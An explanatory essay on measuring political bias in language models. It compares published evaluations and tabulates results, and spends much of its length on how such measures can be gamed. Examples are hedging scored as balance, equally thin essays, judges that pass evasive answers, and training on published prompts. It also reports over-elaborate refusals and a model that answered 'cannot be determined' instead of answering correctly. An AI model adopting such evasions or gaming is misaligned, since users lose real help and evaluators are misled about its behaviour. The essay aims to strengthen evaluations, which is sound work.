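Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, with nine kinds of task that include persuasive essays, analytical questions and funny stories. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades three things separately:

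- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the two responses are similarly helpful.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of responses that include substantial counterarguments, caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals are the share of responses that do not engage with the request.

To assess even-handedness, the judge sees both responses and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the published code.

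In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Phan and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models for their May 2026 paper:

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 42% | 3% |
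| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 30% | 10% |

The gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 is large, but the two tests differed. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with xAI's system prompt and reasoning turned on, and Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge. Some of the gap is probably real, because Grok 4.3 also scored far below Grok 4.1 Fast on Phan and colleagues' own measure of symmetry, at 25.2% against 47.4%. The 53% score does not measure which side got the better responses, so Grok 4.3 could have favoured the same side every time or different sides on different topics.

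A model that refused every request could score close to 100% for even-handedness, because it would be equally unhelpful to both sides. Anthropic reports the refusal rate separately, which would make this obvious. But a model that wrote two equally thin essays would do well on both measures, because it would have answered both requests and neither essay would be better than the other. To catch that, a developer also needs to grade usefulness, as Phan and colleagues do in their evaluation.

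Some judge models are easier to game than others. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when grading a sample of the responses, sometimes passed pairs in which one response merely said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, or in which one side got noticeably better evidence and deeper arguments. Claude failed these pairs. A model trained with GPT-5 as the judge could therefore learn an evasion that Claude would have penalised.

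A developer that treated a higher score on the measure of opposing perspectives as better could reward heavy hedging. The judge grades hedging from 1 to 5, where 5 means the response hedges so much that its position is hard to make out, and a response counts toward the total if it probably deserves a 4 or 5. Anthropic nevertheless describes a higher percentage as showing that a model considers counterarguments more often. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model as "substantially more likely" than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives, and counts this as an improvement. If the card uses the same scale, some of that improvement could be heavier hedging. Anthropic also reports in the card a tendency toward over-elaborate refusals, though not specifically about politics.

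In later system cards, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform similarly to earlier models on bias and integrity and rarely refuse harmless requests. It reports that Sonnet 5's results are also similar to those of earlier models.

A model can keep a good bias score while becoming less useful. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, looks at the card's results on a standard test of social bias, which isn't about politics. Across recent versions of Claude, accuracy on the questions that had an answer fell from 88% to 81% and then 72%, while Opus 4.8's bias score stayed close to zero. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always said that the answer could not be determined.

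Anthropic checked its judge by comparing it with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when most pairs pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For these two judges it was 0.55, which implies a chance agreement c of about 82%:

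(0.92 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.55, so c ≈ 0.82

The two judges agreed much more than they would have by chance, but the 92% figure greatly overstates their agreement. Consistent judges may also share a mistake that varied human readers would not.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could reproduce the results. Stray and colleagues criticise company evaluations for opaque methods, which seems unfair to Anthropic's. But publishing them makes the test easier to train on. Harris and colleagues built their training prompts from the test's own topic categories and task types, though for a legitimate experiment. A developer who wanted a high score could build prompts the same way and train a model on even-handed responses to them.

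### Approval from both sides

The measures above use a judge model to decide what counts as balanced, whereas Stray and colleagues ask people who disagree with each other. They define the neutral response to a contested question as the one that gets the most approval from both sides while keeping that approval equal.

A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response gets higher average approval from one side of an issue without getting lower average approval from the other. The neutral response is the one on this frontier whose average approval differs least between the two sides. Equal approval alone is not enough, because both sides might dislike a refusal equally, but the frontier requirement rules out that refusal if another response pleases both sides more.

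To test this, they chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted ten prompts per issue from real Reddit posts. Each prompt got eight responses. Five were the default responses of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were one response for each side and a balanced response that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs.

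The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and read one response on each. They did not know which model had written it. They then rated seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). Average approval was as follows:

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
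|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Readers on each side approved of the balanced response about 8% less than the response that took their own side. Compared with GPT's default, the balanced response raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by only 0.03 among liberals. It was the best response by the study's definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type was best on more than 15%. Each issue had only about 186 ratings for each type of response, split between the two sides, so the winner on any single issue is less certain than the averages.

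Grok's default responses show why the definition needs the frontier. On average, the two sides approved of them almost equally, but they reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues, because other responses usually pleased both sides more. They also favored the liberal side on some issues, such as abortion, and the conservative side on others, such as deportation. A developer who measured only the average difference in approval between the sides would have rated Grok's responses as neutral as the balanced ones.

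Approval still rarely passed 0.70 on either side, a little below "agree" on the scale. Some large losses also don't show in the averages. On abortion, the balanced response lost 26% among conservatives, and on moving police funding to social services it lost 14% among liberals. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

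This creates a problem if the measure becomes a target. Suppose people on one side mark down any response that mentions their opponents, while people on the other side tolerate it. To make approval equal, a model would have to favor the less tolerant side, for example by weakening its opponents' arguments, so that side would benefit from being hard to please. Stray and colleagues expect readers to notice and reject weak arguments for their own side, which would limit the problem, but a tolerant reader may not know what a better argument would look like.

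The easiest way to score well is to copy the winning format, two agreeable paragraphs and a remark about trade-offs, whatever the user asked. That would fail a user who wanted a speech. The participants had not asked the questions themselves, so their ratings may also differ from those of users with a task to finish. A model could also leave out facts that both sides find unwelcome. Stray and colleagues expect approval to favour accuracy, because people object to misleading claims against their own side, but they leave testing this to future research.

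Recruiting people for every round of training would be expensive, which makes this measure harder to game than the others. Stray and colleagues suggest automating it with simulated respondents, checked against their data. More developers could then use the test, but it would also be cheap enough to train on, and a model could learn to tailor its answers to the simulated respondents.

### Writing tasks and steering range

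*IssueBench*, a collection of realistic writing requests by Röttger and others, has nearly 12,000 prompts for each issue. Learning a separate answer to each prompt would be pointless, and a habit tied to one wording would do little to improve a model's score. But if the measure records only which side a text supports, a model that wrote the same noncommittal page for every neutral request would look perfectly neutral. The researcher would also need to grade whether each text fulfilled the request, and to count refusals separately from neutral texts.

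Another approach is to measure how far instructions can move a model in each direction. This matters to users who want help with one side of an argument, which a single position on the map cannot show. Debevc and colleagues' experiment with assigned roles gives an idea of what such an audit might find. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 without a role, and ranged from −7.42 to +6.94 with one. The middle of this range is:

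(−7.42 + 6.94) / 2 = −0.24

The model leaned left by default but could move almost equally far from the centre on either side. A developer would have to measure both the default and the range to see this.

Steering range is also easy to game, because a model that agrees with whatever its user believes would score well. An audit based on a questionnaire would also have all the questionnaire's format problems. Asking for essays, as Bruinsma and colleagues did with supportive and opposing prompts, would be better if someone also compared the quality of the essays for each side.

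### Can judge models recognise balance?

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested three judge models before relying on them. Each judge scored a clearly left-leaning response, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges' scores were close to each other. The left-leaning response averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, which is on the left side of the scale.

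If the balanced response was truly balanced, training a model to score zero with these judges would push it to the right of balance. But there was only one example of each kind, and the balanced response could itself have leaned slightly left. Developers would need many such examples, written by people from both sides, to distinguish between these possibilities.

The rest of the study puts models into 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute about joining a union, and raises the pressure over four stages. The models committed to a position more strongly than when asked directly, with average commitment rising from 3.08 to 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven of the eight models leaned left on average, with scores between about 25 and 39, and would still do so after subtracting the judges' 15.5 points, though that correction is rough. A model trained to answer direct questions neutrally might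 not stay neutral in role-play, so scenarios like these are a useful check. But the scores became more sensitive to wording in the later stages, so a small change between two versions is hard to interpret.

### What use is left for questionnaires?

Questionnaires are still the easiest test to run. The Political Compass Test takes only 62 short answers, so a developer could run it on every version of a model. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that models from the same company get inconsistent scores, with GPT-5.6 farthest left and GPT-4o among the most moderate. A difference like that between two versions would be a good reason to compare how they write.

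An alarm based on this score will sometimes go off for no political reason, since Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on non-political data often changes the score. It can also miss political changes. In 2025, Grok's answers moved right on some subjects and left on others, and an average would have hidden much of that. Comparing versions statement by statement would catch more of these changes. The developer should also use several wordings, because a change of wording alone can reverse a model's answers.

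A questionnaire could also serve as a held-out check, a test that nobody uses in training. Phan and colleagues used forced policy choices this way after training on open requests, and the result was informative because they had not rewarded it. The Political Compass Test is a poor candidate because its statements have been public for more than two decades and are probably in training data. New, unpublished statements would be better.

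Even secret statements lose their value if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the model scores best on them, because some of that version's apparent neutrality will be luck. An outside auditor could hold the statements and test the model on them only rarely, as could a government agency whose contract allows it to run its own assessments.

### Safeguards against gaming

The known ways of gaming these measures suggest several safeguards, and researchers have tried most of them at least once:

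| Safeguard | What it should catch | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen formats | Balance learned for one kind of prompt | Phan and colleagues tested their trained model on Anthropic's prompts and on forced choices |
| Different judges for training and testing | Text that suits one judge | Phan and colleagues' model kept the highest average under four judges |
| Several wordings | Answers that depend on the phrasing | Röttger and colleagues, Phan and colleagues, and Khetan and Khetan all varied the wording |
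| Separate refusal rates | Neutral scores that come from declining | Anthropic reports refusals separately, averaged over both sides, and Phan and colleagues did the same for their trained model |
| Human raters from both sides | Slants that judge models share | Stray and colleagues used them to rate existing models |
| Sample responses of known quality | Judges that misplace the centre or reward empty text | Khetan and Khetan used three samples, none of them deliberately empty |

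Phan and colleagues applied the first four to only one model, a small one they had trained for neutrality. Human raters have shown that they can tell existing responses apart, but it is unknown whether their approval would remain a good guide after a developer trained a model to win it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions might reveal problems that no score covers, but their results are hard to compare between models.

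Reporting refusals separately for each side would take almost no extra work. Anthropic averages its refusal rate over each pair of prompts, which can hide uneven refusals. Its even-handedness score should detect most of these, but it would not show readers which side the model had refused.

A developer could also test the judge before training begins, with little effort, by writing four answers for it to grade: a detailed and balanced one, a deliberately vague one that mentions both sides, an open refusal, and a well-argued answer for one side. If the vague answer scores as well as the detailed one, training on that judge's grades will not favor the detailed one.
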